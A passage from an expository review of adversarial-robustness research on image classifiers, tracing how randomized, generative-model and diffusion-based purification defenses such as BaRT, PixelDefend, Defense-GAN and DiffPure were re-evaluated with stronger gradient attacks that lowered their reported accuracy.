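These theorems apply to well-chosen mixtures, and a random defense isn't necessarily one. The mixture in the coin-flip example helps because its two classifiers fail on different changes. The ten-out-of-ten result shows that the versions of a network produced by resizing fail on the same changes. Pruned networks also share the original's weaknesses, since gradients from the original wouldn't otherwise have worked so well. Randomness has a separate, firmer use in randomized smoothing, where added noise makes it possible to prove a guarantee.

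### A barrage of transformations

An obvious reply is that pruning and resizing weren't random enough. Raff and co-authors pursued this idea in 2019 with Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which picks several image transformations at random, such as swirling, blurring, JPEG compression and colour changes, and applies them in a random order with random settings. They reported robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defenses on ImageNet. Their strongest attack combined EOT with BPDA, using small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations. *Beware the Black-Box* notes that they ran no black-box attacks.

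BaRT's developers couldn't release their code, so Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt the defense in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* and tested it on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. At a budget of 16/255, the attack with imitation networks left 52.3% accuracy. Replacing every transformation with the identity function in the backward pass left 36.5%. The best attack, which used the exact gradient wherever a transformation had one and an imitation network elsewhere, left 25.2%.

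The imitation networks were poor because each of their output pixels depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, and a crop can move part of a 224-pixel image much farther than that. The networks were also trained only on unaltered images, whereas BaRT applies most of its transformations to images that earlier ones have already altered. One bad imitation in the chain can spoil the whole gradient. These problems limit what can be concluded from BPDA's success against pruning. Dhillon and Carlini warn that careless use of BPDA often makes an attack weaker.

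Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build a stronger defense from random transformations. They assembled 33 differentiable transformations and used an automatic search to find the most robust combination of strengths and frequencies. The table gives the results for this tuned defense.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Imagenette, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| PGD with EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
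| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, the standard method overstated accuracy by at least 64 points because of variance, even though every gradient was exact and the attacker averaged over random draws.

Part of the variance in the gradients came from the loss. Ordinary EOT computes the cross-entropy loss for each draw and averages the results. Cross-entropy gradients shrink as confidence rises, so draws on which the network is very confident contribute almost nothing and a few others dominate the average. The new attack averages the logits over the draws and uses a logit-difference loss. Sitawarin and colleagues measured less variation between gradients with this loss than with the alternatives. They reduced the variation further by giving more weight to the gradient that passes through the network's skip connections, the shortcuts around its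 layers.

The other main change was momentum, which carries gradients from earlier steps into the current one and so averages over steps as well as random draws. Momentum with the old loss lowered accuracy to 23%, and the new loss and gradient weighting without momentum lowered it to 51%. All three together lowered it to 6.3%.

AutoAttack was the least effective attack, though testers often rely on it to expose masking. To save time, it stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it. Against a random defense, that mistake may be due to chance, and the network often classifies the same image correctly on the next random draw.

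The CIFAR-10 result is more open to dispute, because the tuned defense kept 29.9% accuracy where an undefended network had 0%. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) describes BaRT as one of the few defenses still robust to tailored attacks, citing 29% on CIFAR-10. That looks like the same result, which was measured on the tuned defense, not on BaRT itself. The 29.9% is still an upper bound, and two deterministic networks with adversarial training scored 45.3% and 46.9% in the same study. Adding adversarial training to the random defense raised its accuracy to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7% on Imagenette, where the new attack needs more than a thousand steps to do its full damage and the team could run only 50 per image during training.

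### A costlier attack on the same boundary

Randomness does make attacks require more computation. In the sampling calculation, the number of draws the attacker needs grows with the square of the noise, so doubling the noise quadruples the draws. Dhillon and colleagues estimated that computing one gradient for 512 images on eight GPUs would take about 0.6 hours with 100 draws and about six hours with 1,000.

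But extra noise of this kind doesn't move the decision boundary. The same changes still fool the network, and an attacker with enough time will find them. Athalye and colleagues argue that making a defense take ten times as long to attack doesn't in itself make it more robust, and they consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially in a test. The attacker also needs the extra computation only to find a change that works on nearly every draw. After that, the same change can keep fooling the defense without any further search.

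The added effort matters more to an attacker who can only query a system and may have to pay for each query or avoid notice. Gao accepts, in slides on random defenses, that they make black-box attacks harder. This has some practical value, but it is evidence about the effort an attack takes, not about robust accuracy.

The paper behind those slides, *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), found that most random defenses lack the randomness to withstand even ordinary PGD, without EOT. The 400-step calculation above may explain why. This finding is harder to reconcile with the results for pruning, because attacks using more than 10,000 steps with averaged gradients mostly failed against the correct version.

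Gao and colleagues also identified a trade-off between robustness and invariance. An invariant network gives the same answer whichever transformation the defense picks. Without invariance, the defense would ruin accuracy on ordinary images. But if a transformation hardly changes the network's response to an ordinary image, it probably hardly changes the response to an attacked one. Training the network on transformed images therefore restores its accuracy but weakens the protection.

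Results in the resizing paper fit this. Xie and colleagues also tried random brightness changes of a kind the networks had seen in training. Against the single-step attack with a budget of two brightness levels, Inception v3 had 34.9% accuracy with these changes, barely more than the 33.2% it had without a defense. Resizing and padding raised its accuracy to 65.1%. The difference may be due to the brightness changes being milder, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

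Gao's slides describe random preprocessing as unpromising and recommend exploring other uses of randomness. The defender might choose at random between networks that have little in common, or between independent patches of the image, so that a change that works against one choice fails against another, as was the case when the coin flip helped.

### Masking without the usual signs

Transfer attacks exposed the weakness of the pruning defense, but other random defenses pass every check on Athalye and colleagues' list of warning signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined one of these, parametric noise injection, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. This defense adds normally distributed noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers, and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. Its designers had looked for all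 five signs and found none.

Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise. Under ten steps of PGD at a budget of 2/255, the plain network kept 65.4% accuracy and the noisy one 70.3%, an apparent gain of about five points. When the attack averaged over 25 noise draws per step, the noisy network kept only 62.7%, making it slightly less robust than the plain one. At 4/255, the same averaging turned an apparent gain of about ten points into a loss of six. A transformer showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

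The checks probably missed this because the noise weakened the gradient without making it useless. On the noisy network, a ten-step attack still beat a one-step attack, leaving 70.3% accuracy instead of 77.6%, and a larger budget still helped the attacker. The five signs reveal an attack that has broken down, whereas this one worked but fell several points short. Athalye and colleagues had said their list might not cover every case, but several later papers used it as proof that a defense didn't rely on masking.

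Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checks, but warn that even this may not be enough. Eustratiadis and colleagues found the same year that EOT's averaging over random draws can leave the loss surface rough. They tested four noise-based defenses whose developers had already used EOT. On CIFAR-10, smoothing the loss in a 100-step attack lowered the accuracy of parametric noise injection from 31.4% to 13.7%. It also lowered the accuracy of the strongest defense, weight-covariance alignment, which adds correlated noise, from 58.6% to 37.6%.

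## PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, which project images with a generative model

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, both from ICLR 2018, are purification defenses. They replace each input image with a similar one from a generative model's learned distribution of natural images, then classify the replacement. DiffPure later did this with a diffusion model.

Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrangements. Researchers call this part the data manifold. A classifier learns only from images on the manifold, so its answers elsewhere are unreliable. Both defenses are based on the idea that if attacks work by pushing an image off the manifold, moving it back should restore the right answer.

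*PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) tested part of this argument with PixelCNN, a network that assigns a probability to every image. Adversarial changes of up to eight brightness levels made CIFAR-10 images systematically less probable. Random changes of the same size did too, but an undefended ResNet still classified 87% of the randomly changed images correctly, so low probability alone doesn't explain the classifier's mistakes on adversarial images. The defense also works only if the classifier is right about nearly every probable image close to the original, which this experiment didn't test.

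### One colour value at a time

PixelCNN treats an image as a sequence of values x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and multiplies the probability of each value given the earlier ones:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within 16 brightness levels of the input. An exact search would take far too long. Song and colleagues tried a standard gradient-based optimizer, but from most starting points it made the image less probable.

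PixelDefend uses a greedy search that runs through the image row by row. If an input value is 120, the search can replace it with any value from 104 to 136. It picks the value in that range that PixelCNN rates most probable given the values already chosen, then moves on and never revisits the choice.

With an attack budget of eight levels, PixelDefend raised the ResNet's accuracy under the most successful attack from 0% to 46%. The defended ResNet had about 80% accuracy under DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Without an attack, PixelDefend lowered accuracy from 92% to 85%. The attacks targeted the classifier alone, so they tested the defense only against an attacker unaware of it.

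### What happens to a gradient in a long loop

An attacker who knows about PixelDefend can try to differentiate through the search. This requires unrolling it, which means treating every step of the loop as another stage of one long network. If each step computes a new state sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, x) from the previous state and the image x, then after T steps the chain rule gives

ds_T/dx = Σₖ (∂s_T/∂s_T₋₁ · … · ∂sₖ₊₁/∂sₖ) · ∂f/∂x at step k

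Each factor in the brackets is a Jacobian, a table of slopes that shows how each number in one state changes with each number in the previous state. The influence of an early step is multiplied by all the later Jacobians.

If the state is a single number, each Jacobian is a slope. A hundred slopes of 0.9 multiply to 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003, and a hundred slopes of 1.1 multiply to 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14,000. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains that the eigenvalues of the Jacobians play much the same role for larger states.

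A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so PixelDefend makes 3,072 choices in a row, each of which requires a pass through PixelCNN. Backpropagating through these steps multiplies many factors together. If each factor is 0.9, the product rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic after roughly 1,000 of them, as in the ballot readers. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it can still use a gradient of 0.00003, but not one that has rounded to zero.

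An exploding gradient fails differently: it is correct, but only over a tiny distance. Suppose the final output is a pixel value between 0 and 1 and its slope is 14,000. The slope can hold only over an input change of about 0.00007, or about a fiftieth of one brightness level, because a longer move in a straight line would take the output out of its range. Like the gradient in a k-WTA network, it is almost useless for predicting the effect of the changes an attacker can make.

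Metz and colleagues found this in a simulation of a walking robot. The variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps, even though the average loss was smooth and they used 64-bit numbers. They point out that in such systems, a gradient estimated from loss values alone can be more accurate than one estimated from exact derivatives.

### PixelDefend falls from 46% to 9%

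Song and colleagues tried an attack on the whole system. They built a differentiable version of PixelDefend, unrolled it and ran an iterative attack. The gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged, so the computed gradient had presumably become exactly zero. The attack took about ten hours to process 100 images.

The PixelDefend paper concluded that adversarial examples for the combined system were hard to find in general, and gave two further reasons. The researchers' own optimizer had already failed on PixelCNN's probability landscape. They had also trained PixelCNN and the classifier separately, so they argued that a change that made an image more probable was unlikely to also make the classifier wrong. They released their code and invited others to attack the system.

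Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend using BPDA, with the identity function replacing the search. The identity function is a good approximation because PixelDefend can't change any pixel value by more than 16 levels. Accuracy fell from 46% to 9% at a budget of 0.031, though the comparison isn't exact because they used a newer version of PixelCNN and a different classifier. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust.

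The computation was also manageable. PixelDefend could process 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second, so the purification in a 100-step BPDA attack would take about 28 seconds per image.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) confirmed the result with SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients. SPSA is a finite-difference method that shifts every pixel up or down at random. In the paper's standardised version of the original test, PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy, but under SPSA it kept less than 10%. Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the true worst-case loss and the loss the attack finds. Measured in accuracy, PixelDefend's obscurity to the original attack was at least 65 percentage points.

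### Defense-GAN searches for the nearest digit

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, purified images with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator G turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image, and training makes those images resemble the training data. To classify an image x, Defense-GAN looks for the z whose image is closest to x, then gives G(z) to the classifier instead of x. It searches by gradient descent:

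zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η · ∇_z ‖G(zₜ) − x‖²

The standard version of Defense-GAN takes 200 gradient descent steps from each of ten random starting points and keeps the closest match to the input. Samangouei and colleagues argued that this process made the defense resilient because a white-box attacker would have to unroll all 200 steps.

Their evidence came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where one classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 94.7% with 25 steps of search to 98.8% with 200. But a longer search also reconstructs ordinary digits better. Another classifier's accuracy without any attack rose from 92.7% to 98.6% over the same range in the same study, so the improvement under attack may have nothing to do with robustness.

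The original results also show a sign of masking. The table compares single-step attacks with a budget of 0.3 on four classifiers protected by Defense-GAN. The transfer attacks came from two substitute models.

| Classifier | White-box attack | Transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98.8% | 93.1% and 91.4% |
| B | 95.6% | 90.6% and 88.4% |
| C | 98.9% | 93.6% and 92.2% |
| D | 98.0% | 92.7% and 91.6% |

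The transfer attacks did better than the white-box attacks every time, although the white-box attacker knew everything about the defense, including its random starting points. Samangouei and colleagues noticed that hiding the starting points made little difference. Randomness was therefore probably not the main obstacle to the white-box attacks, which suggests that the obstacle was the gradient through the loop.

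The number of steps may not be the real problem either. Take a generator that simply outputs z, with a step size of 0.05. Each step then computes

zₜ₊₁ = 0.9 · zₜ + 0.1 · x

The loop should lose its dependence on the starting point, and after 100 steps only 0.00003 of that point remains. But x enters at every step, and its contributions add up to a slope of 0.99997. A perfect projection would have a slope of 1, so the gradient with respect to the image is fine.

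*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) explains that, under standard regularity conditions, the derivative of an unrolled optimizer converges to the right value, though its error may grow at first. This convergence is not assured for a deep generator, because the distance ‖G(z) − x‖ has many separate valleys. A slight change to x can send the search across a boundary into another valley, and *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) notes that crossing such a boundary is enough to make gradients explode. A slight change to x can also change which of the ten searches ends closest to x, which makes the output jump.

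### Misclassified digits that the generator can draw

Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by searching for z directly. They minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier gets G(z) wrong and c sets the balance between a small change and a wrong answer. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so nothing has a chance to vanish or explode. They call this reparameterization. It found a misclassified image for every digit they tried, in under a minute each.

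These adversarial examples lie exactly on the generator's manifold, so a perfect projection would return them unchanged and the classifier would still get them wrong. Projecting an image onto the manifold therefore can't guarantee a correct answer.

Restricting the attacker to the manifold increased the average Euclidean length of the change from 1.45, for the undefended classifier, to about 2.1. The true increase may be smaller, because an attacker could also use an image off the manifold that projects to a misclassified one.

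### Why the real defense was harder to attack

The same images mostly failed against the actual Defense-GAN. Its search is imperfect, so it usually returns a slightly different image even when the input is already G(z), and that difference can undo the attack.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real projection with BPDA. The attack succeeded 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy. Its changes had a Euclidean length of up to about 4.0 for a 784-pixel digit, which they reported as 0.0051 after dividing by the number of pixels. They counted Defense-GAN as only partially broken.

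That verdict was right at the time. The attack on the manifold refuted the reasoning behind the defense, but it worked against an idealised projection that nobody had built. In principle, the errors in an actual projection could have given real protection. The pruning case shows that a result on one version of a defense can be a poor guide to another.

But the 55% was only an upper bound, and BPDA had an obvious weakness here. It approximated the search with the identity function, but a search that can jump between local minima may not respond to small changes in the same way. Any protection that came from the search's inaccuracy would also have been awkward to rely on, because a more accurate search would reconstruct ordinary digits better but bring the defense closer to the perfect projection that the attacker could already defeat.

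A 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) closed most of the gap. It also searched over z, but it added random noise τ to the generated image and looked for the z that maximised the average loss:

max E[L(C(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖), y)] over all z with ‖G(z) − x‖ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

Here C is the classifier, L is a logit-difference loss, and σ sets the size of the noise, which stands in for the projection's errors. An image that still fools the classifier under 100 different random shifts will probably also fool it under the shift the real search produces. The attack applies EOT to an imperfect optimizer without differentiating through Defense-GAN's loop.

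Accuracy fell to 3% with the settings Athalye and colleagues had used, which gave the search 20,000 steps and 20 starting points. With the original 200 steps and ten starting points, the reconstructions varied more from run to run, so Jalal and colleagues tried six larger noise levels for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%. The 3% figure is more reliable because several attempts per image give a random defense more chances to fail by luck.

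Neither figure rules out some robustness to smaller changes. A length of 4.0 is large for MNIST, and Jalal and colleagues tested their own adversarially trained classifiers only at 1.5 and 2.5. At 4.0, some of the generated digits might look ambiguous even to a person. But the original single-step attack allowed even larger changes, up to a length of 8.4 when all 784 pixels change by 0.3, and Defense-GAN had appeared to withstand it almost perfectly.

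Jalal and colleagues also used the generator to improve adversarial training, by searching its outputs for pairs of similar images that the classifier labelled differently. For perturbations of length 1.5, this raised accuracy under 40-step PGD from 89.9% to 96.3%. At length 2.5, accuracy was still 95.2%. Such a small drop could mean that the classifier is very robust or that PGD failed to find adversarial examples that exist, and their comparison used no other attack.

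Later defenses have also run an optimization for each image they classify. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested a representative set of these defenses and found that none significantly improved on ordinary, static defenses. Some made the underlying model both slower and less robust.

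## DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model

DiffPure is a purification defense like PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, but it uses a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. In its first tests it kept about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, more than adversarially trained networks of the same design. Later evaluations with better gradients and longer attacks measured accuracy as low as about 46%. An undefended classifier has 0% accuracy under the same kind of attack, so the dispute is now about how much of DiffPure's remaining accuracy is genuine.

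### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training adds random noise to images at many strengths, and a network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a little of the predicted noise.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used only the last part of this process. DiffPure first adds a moderate amount of noise to the input x in a single calculation:

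xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here ε is normally distributed noise, and aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. DiffPure then removes the noise gradually. In the usual discrete version, each step computes

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − bₜ/√(1 − aₜ) · n(xₜ, t)) / √(1 − bₜ) + √bₜ · z

where n is the network's noise prediction, bₜ is the noise level of the step, and z is a small amount of fresh noise. An ordinary classifier labels the result. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs any retraining.

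On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses 100 of the model's 1,000 steps. With the standard noise schedule, aₜ is then about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1. That is roughly 41 brightness levels, five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move further apart as the noise increases, and described the attack as "washed out". But the theorem doesn't establish how close the distributions are after 100 steps. An attack that uses its full budget shifts all 3,072 pixel values in chosen directions, while the noise in different pixels mostly cancels, so the shift along the direction of the attack is still about ten times the standard deviation of the noise. The noise alone therefore can't hide the attack, and the denoising network has to distinguish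 the attacker's pattern from the content of a natural image. More noise would hide the pattern but also damage the image, so accuracy on ordinary images falls as the noise increases.

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, averaging gradients over 20 noise draws. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and perturbations of up to 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images. This was 5.44 points higher than the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra training data.

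### Getting a gradient through 100 denoising steps

Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every layer until it uses them. Each denoising step runs a large network, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes, which suggests that 100 steps would need about 200 gigabytes. Testers have found four ways around this memory limit.

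BPDA with the identity function avoids the problem by leaving the purifier out of the gradient. This approach broke PixelDefend, but a denoiser can mix information from different pixels, which the identity function ignores. Suppose a purifier replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the loss rises by 3 for each unit of brightness in the first purified pixel and falls by 1 for each unit in the second. An attacker using the identity function would brighten the first pixel and darken the second. Equal changes leave the average unchanged, so the attack does nothing. The correct gradient is 1 for both pixels. Brightening both by one unit raises the average by one unit and the loss by 2.

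The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used for their main results, treats denoising as a differential equation. It stores only the final image, then solves the equation in reverse to recover the earlier ones, along with a second equation that carries the gradient, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The method is exact in theory, but a numerical solver takes finite steps, so the recovered images don't exactly match the ones produced during denoising.

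For example, a process might shrink a number by a tenth at each step. Reversing the underlying equation with the same step size multiplies the number by 1.1 at each step, and 0.9 × 1.1 is 0.99. After 100 steps forwards and 100 back, a starting value of 1 becomes 0.37. With ten times as many steps, each a tenth as long, it becomes 0.90. In a denoising network, an error like this means that the attacker computes slopes at images the purifier never produced. Nie and colleagues checked for this problem by making their steps ten times shorter, and robust accuracy barely changed.

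Lee and Kim's surrogate process computes gradients through a shorter version of the purifier. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, so they attacked the 100-step DiffPure with gradients from a 20-step version that fitted in memory. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient of the 20-step version, which differs slightly from the defense being attacked.

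Gradient checkpointing computes the exact gradient of the unmodified defense. It saves the image at each step and discards everything the network computed in between. During the backward pass, it recalculates one step at a time, uses the intermediate results, and discards them again. This mainly adds the time of an extra forward pass. The recalculation has to use the same random noise as the original run, or the gradient will combine two different purifications.

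### Lee and Kim's comparison

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure and four other defenses on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. GDMP also uses a diffusion model, but repeats the purification four times and steers each result towards the input image. ADP is a similar method that needs at most eight steps. DISCO uses a small network to estimate a clean colour for every pixel. SODEF passes the classifier's internal features through a differential equation designed to pull nearby points to the same stable point, without using a diffusion model.

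| Defense | Original type of gradient | Accuracy | Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38% | Surrogate | 46.84% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | Surrogate | 24.06% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.91% | Exact | 33.48% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | Exact | 0.00% |
| SODEF | Adjoint | 57.76% | Exact | 49.28% |

Both DiffPure figures come from PGD with averaging over noise draws, so the 27.5-point difference is due to the gradient. The BPDA attacks took 100 steps and PGD took 200, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 33 to 52 points.

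The SODEF result is a useful check because SODEF is deterministic and small enough for ordinary backpropagation. The underlying classifier had 53.69% accuracy without SODEF. SODEF appears to add about four points of robustness when evaluated with adjoint gradients, but to remove more than four when evaluated with exact gradients. The exact gradient found more adversarial examples against the same defense, so the adjoint attack must have missed some.

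BPDA also gave misleading results when Lee and Kim compared versions of GDMP. Accuracy under BPDA was 75.23% without steering towards the input and 74.02% with steering based on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. A tester would probably have chosen the SSIM version because it was more accurate on ordinary images. Under the surrogate attack, however, accuracy was 38.44% without steering and only 6.88% with SSIM steering. Steering probably restores some of the attack along with the detail, because it pulls the purified image back towards the attacker's input.

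The surrogate attack was stronger when the gradient calculation used more steps. DiffPure's accuracy was 62.93% with four steps, 50.12% with ten and 46.84% with 20. Even the four-step attack was stronger than the one using the adjoint method. The trend suggests that an attack using the exact gradient might be slightly stronger than the 20-step surrogate.

Lee and Kim blamed the numerical solver for the adjoint method's poor results. This explanation fits the results for a version of DiffPure that uses an ordinary differential equation to remove noise without adding any back. With ten steps in both the defense and the attack, this version kept 70.47% accuracy under adjoint gradients and 35.96% under exact ones. Nie and colleagues had tested the same kind of defense with AutoAttack and reported only 39.86%, so the adjoint method can apparently work on this version when the solver is more accurate.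 They also found that shorter steps made no difference to the standard, random version. Solver error explains that result less well, and its cause is less clear.

This also changes how to interpret an experiment in the original paper. Nie and colleagues compared the random version's 70.64% with the 39.86% and suggested that the random noise made DiffPure more robust. With the better gradients, the figures are 46.84% and 35.96%. Noise still seems to help, but by about 11 points rather than the 31 in the first tests.

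### AutoAttack chose its examples badly

When Lee and Kim used AutoAttack with the surrogate gradient, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy, almost 17 points more than under PGD. For ADP, the difference was 26 points. AutoAttack ran for 100 steps and PGD for 200, but there was a more specific problem.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, traced it to the code in AutoAttack's version for random defenses. The program accepted an image as adversarial after a single wrong answer, the same weakness that Sitawarin and colleagues had found with random transformations. Liu and colleagues changed the program to classify each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. DiffPure's score fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, close to its 55.96% under their PGD attack.

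The original evaluation contained a hint of this. Nie and colleagues noticed that AutoAttack's standard version, meant for deterministic defenses, sometimes lowered DiffPure's accuracy more than the version for randomized defenses. They reported the lower of the two results, but both attacks used the adjoint gradient.

A gradient-free attack wouldn't necessarily have exposed the overestimate. Lee and Kim also designed their own defense, which purifies an image eight times with increasing amounts of noise. The Square attack left it with 89.38% accuracy, hardly less than its 90.16% on ordinary images, while PGD with the surrogate gradient left 55.82%. Even if the gradient attack had left accuracy 30 points higher, it would still have beaten Square, so a tester comparing the two would have seen no sign of a problem.

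### Why later figures differ

Studies since 2023 have reported accuracies between 46% and 56% for DiffPure under attack, but the attacks weren't equally strong. Liu and colleagues used checkpointing to compute exact gradients, and describe DiffPure's accuracy as falling from a claimed 70.64% to an actual 55.96%. To save time, their main attack used only 20 steps with ten noise draws per step. When they used 200 steps and 20 draws, accuracy fell to 48.93%.

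Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) also used checkpointing in *ADBM*, with 200 steps and 20 draws, and obtained 45.83%. The table lists the main CIFAR-10 results, all at a budget of 8/255.

| Study | Gradient | Attack | Noise draws per step | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 20 | 512 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD, 200 steps | 20 | 512 | 74.38% |
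| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | AutoAttack | 20 | 512 | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps | 20 | 512 | 46.84% |
| Liu and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 20 steps | 10 | 1,024 | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 200 steps | 20 | 1,024 | 48.93% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 200 steps | 20 | 512 | 45.83% |

A short attack with an exact gradient did worse than a long one with the surrogate gradient. Long attacks with the two gradients gave results within about three points of each other. With 512 images, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about two points, so these differences could be due to chance. The classifiers also differed, since Liu and colleagues trained their own.

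Li and colleagues argue that all the earlier adaptive evaluations were insufficient and had overestimated DiffPure's robustness. They criticize the adjoint results, Lee and Kim's surrogate, and an evaluation by Chen and co-authors that put robustness at 53.52%. Their case against the adjoint results is strong, but their case against the surrogate is weaker than it looks, because they compare their 45.83% with the 51.13% that Lee and Kim reported for a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16. On WideResNet-28-10, Lee and Kim had already reported 46.84%, only one point higher than Li and colleagues' result. The exact gradient is still preferable because a tester doesn't have to guess whether the shorter purifier is a good enough substitute.

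Liu and colleagues say that DiffAttack, an attack on diffusion purifiers by Kang, Song and Li, followed a protocol similar to theirs. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) applies checkpointing to purifiers based on diffusion models and energy models, and reports vulnerabilities that approximate gradients had missed. It also warns that the choice of random purifications can substantially change the reported accuracy. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another diffusion defense, still uses approximate gradients. It calls the surrogate the most precise approximation available and follows Lee and Kim's evaluation method.

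Computing exact gradients is slow even with enough memory. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws runs the purifier 4,000 times per image, which takes 400,000 forward passes through DiffPure's network, not counting the recalculation and the backward passes. Lee and Kim estimated that a single experiment with only 30 denoising steps would take almost ten days on one A100 GPU.

Researchers are more tempted to shorten the attack on large images, where doing so also causes a larger error. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, Liu and colleagues' diffusion purifier kept 46.92% accuracy after a 20-step attack with 10 draws, but 35.31% after 200 steps with 20 draws. The longer test took about seven days on eight GPUs. Lee and Kim had used only 20 steps on ImageNet when they found that DiffPure kept 38.71% accuracy, about the same as the 39.11% of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A longer attack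 would probably have lowered DiffPure's accuracy by several percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure now scores below adversarial training, reversing the earlier result. Lee and Kim measured 66.01% accuracy under PGD for an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 and 46.84% for DiffPure, although they attacked the trained network for only 20 steps. They also tested the two defenses together, which had looked promising with adjoint gradients. An adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24% when they put a diffusion purifier in front of it, and to 52.97% when the purifier used twice as many noising steps. Croce and colleagues had found similar drops with some other defenses that run a computation on each test image.

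Purification may keep an advantage against types of attack that adversarial training didn't cover. In the original tests, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 4.8% accuracy when the attacker slightly warped the image, and DiffPure kept 55.0%. The 55.0% figure came from adjoint gradients and is probably too high. But Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model specifically to remove adversarial changes, and under their stronger evaluation it was still much more robust than adversarial training to unfamiliar attacks. On CIFAR-10, their model was on average 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure.

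### Gradient code with a missing term

An evaluator can choose an exact method and still compute the wrong gradient. *TARO* (2026) describes a mistake that is easy to make with purifiers that run an optimization. Such a purifier improves an image x by moving it down the slope of some score E, for example one that a diffusion model supplies:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η · ∇E(xₖ)

To attack it, the attacker has to differentiate this step. The slope ∇E also depends on xₖ, so the result contains the second derivatives of E, known as the Hessian:

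∂xₖ₊₁/∂xₖ = I − η · ∇²E(xₖ)

where I is the identity matrix. Common deep learning software doesn't keep the information needed for second derivatives unless the programmer requests it. With the default setting, the program treats ∇E(xₖ) as a constant, and the second term disappears without an error message.

Without the Hessian term, the computed derivative of every step is I, so the supposedly exact white-box attack becomes BPDA with the identity function. The two-pixel purifier shows how much this can matter, because this update averages the two pixels when E is half their squared difference and η is 0.5. An attacker who loses the Hessian brightens one pixel and darkens the other, which achieves nothing. *TARO* points out that averaging over noise draws doesn't help, since every draw lacks the same term. An evaluation of such a purifier needs both the complete derivative and the averaging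 over noise draws.

GDMP's steering is also a slope computed inside the purification loop, so the same mistake is possible there. That mistake might help explain why, with SSIM steering, Lee and Kim measured 6.88% accuracy for GDMP and Liu and colleagues measured 38.18%. But Liu and colleagues' attack used a tenth as many steps and half as many noise draws, which could explain the whole difference.

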